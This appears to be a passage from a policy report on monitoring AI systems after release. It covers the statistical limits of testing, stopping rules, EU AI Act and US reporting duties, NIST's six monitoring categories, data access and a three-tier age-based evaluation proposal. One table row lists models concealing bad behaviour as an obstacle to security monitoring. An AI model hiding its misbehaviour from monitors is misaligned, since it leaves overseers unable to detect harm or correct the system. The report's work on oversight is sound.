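A company might also use monitoring as an excuse to release a system too early, arguing that it will catch any problems later. By then the problems will have harmed people. The company should also test before release, but testing only works for fairly common harms. If 3,000 test cases produce no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harm-free cases, and test cases may not resemble real use.

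Some rare harms will therefore appear only after release, whatever the company does. It can limit how many people they affect by starting small and setting a stopping rule in advance. For example, it could let the system make 10,000 decisions and promise to stop if three or more cause serious harm. The chance that the company has to stop is 8% if the true rate of serious harm is 1 in 10,000, about a third if it is 2 in 10,000, and 88% if it is 5 in 10,000. The rule is therefore likely to stop a system that is much worse than 1 in 10,000, but not one that is only slightly worse.

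The company has to choose the number before release because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away one of the three cases. Someone also needs the power to enforce the rule, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. Without such a rule, the objection to early release seems hard to answer, especially where the harm is irreversible.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for public benefits. Providers must use the data to check whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements, which is not quite the same as checking whether it harms anyone.

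Providers must describe their monitoring in a plan, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 72 doesn't specify how to analyse the data. The Omnibus also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for the plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can therefore fit the monitoring to the system, but their results will be harder to compare.

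Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives the deadlines as two to fifteen days, depending on the type and severity of the incident. The European Commission, which has published draft guidance, describes early detection of risks as one aim of the duty. But the deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, and there may never be an obvious moment when that happens if the harm builds up over forty conversations, or if a doubled eviction rate only shows in a year's figures.

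Both articles formally apply from 2 August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define and govern those systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties to monitor and report will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt from the Act until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an unchanged credit model indefinitely without complying. This is a problem because drift can make a model less fair even when its design stays the same.

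One reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that has since been updated, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the extra months granted by the Omnibus will not make its duties more workable.

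The Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply. Article 55 requires providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Measure 3.5 of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply, adds monitoring after release. Mengesha and colleagues found no method of analysis there either.

California's SB 53 is narrower. It applies to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. It doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similar. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents. These reporting duties would probably not cover a chatbot that left a million people slightly lonelier.

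### What organisations can monitor in practice

Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is the fullest account of the obstacles to tracking harm over time. It draws on the three workshops and 87 papers, and sorts monitoring into six categories. The examples below apply these categories to a welfare office.

| Category | Example | Obstacle in the report |
|---|---|---|
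| Functionality: does the system work as intended? | Share of refusals that are wrong | Correct answers arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist |
| Operational: is the service consistent? | Hours a month when staff can't get a recommendation | Logs are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors: how do people and the system interact? | How often caseworkers overrule a wrong recommendation | Little research on how people and AI influence each other |
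| Security: can anyone attack or misuse it? | Forged documents that the software accepts | Models may conceal bad behaviour |
| Compliance: does it follow the rules? | Whether staff review every refusal, if the law requires it | Rules are complicated and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? | Whether eligible people have stopped applying | Harm may be spread too thinly to see in any one person |

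Other obstacles apply to every category. Organisations lack trusted methods, trained staff and a reason to share what they find, and competition pushes them to release products quickly. One participant also complained that organisations take months to approve even studies that are exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

Human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues think may mean researchers have neglected them. The report can't show how common or serious each obstacle is, because it records what invited specialists said and what authors wrote, and nobody measured how much harm any of these gaps had allowed.

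The categories also have no obvious place for the person a system harms. A refused applicant may never use the software, so a study of its users would miss her. Nor would her case count as a large-scale impact, because she is only one person. An office could report on all six categories without knowing what happened to anyone it refused. It would do better to choose the harm first, such as eligible people going without money, and then decide which categories of monitoring could help detect it.

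### Who holds the data

An outside evaluator who wanted to follow that harm would need records from several places.

| Who | What they have | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Company that develops the model | Versions of the model, test results, conversations in its own apps | What happens in other companies' products |
| Organisation that uses the system | Applications, decisions and complaints | How the model works, and what became of people it refused |
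| Courts, hospitals and tax offices | Evictions, illnesses and debts | Any sign that AI was involved |
| People affected | What happened to them and how it felt | Knowledge that AI played a part |

Combining these records is partly a legal problem. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and that companies have promised confidentiality to their business customers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no central record of use.

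The Omnibus gives public bodies some help in getting records. A national equality body, for example, can request documents from the authority that supervises AI products, and that authority must obtain them from the provider or the organisation using the system if necessary. For systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand access, order a company to keep its data and appoint independent experts. It supervises most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them, such as the main chatbots. A university researcher who wanted the same records would have to persuade one of these bodies or the company to share them.

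A national statistics office might be the best place to match a welfare office's decisions with court eviction records. It could give evaluators only the totals for each group. Evaluators could then measure the harm without relying on the software company's account, and the company would not see who lost their home.

### A proposal for evaluation in three tiers

Williams and Scurrell's October 2026 proposal would take much of this work away from the companies. The two, who both belonged to OpenAI's network of outside testers, argue that companies test their systems with a typical adult in mind and so miss harms to children, teenagers and older people. They divide life into six stages and name five traits that affect how easily a system can harm someone, such as how well the person understands what the system is and how much authority they have over money or other people.

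Independent evaluators would then work in three tiers. In the first, software simulates many different users to probe the system continuously. In the second, specialists such as child psychologists and experts on ageing investigate whatever looks suspicious. In the third, evaluators monitor real use and compare each age group with its own baseline, because longer sessions might be harmless for adults but a sign of dependency in teenagers. Evaluators would report findings to the company and to regulators by severity rather than number, so one grave case could count for more than many mild ones.

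The proposal addresses some objections to monitoring. It doesn't leave a company to judge its own product, and it uses simulation to find problems before they show up in data from real users. It also calls for escalation thresholds, which could serve as stopping rules if regulators had the power to enforce them.

But separate baselines require a lot of data. To detect a rate doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 in each of six equally large age groups, evaluators would need about 1.4 million cases in total in each period. They would also need to know users' ages, which many people would rather not give. Williams and Scurrell say little about how evaluators would get access to companies' records, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the five traits as measures.

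Audits can become a routine that produces documents without making systems safer. One proposed safeguard is a coverage score, the share of combinations of life stage and risk for which evaluators have a test, a baseline and a threshold for escalation. But a company could reach 100% with tests that don't predict harm, just as a model can pass component measures that nobody has traced to an effect on users. The score would be more useful if it counted only tests with evidence that they predict harm.

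Williams and Scurrell want future research to check whether each tier reveals different kinds of failure. Researchers could run all three tiers on the same chatbot for a year and record which one revealed each problem first. If monitoring real users revealed no problems that simulation and specialists had missed, the intrusion would be hard to justify.
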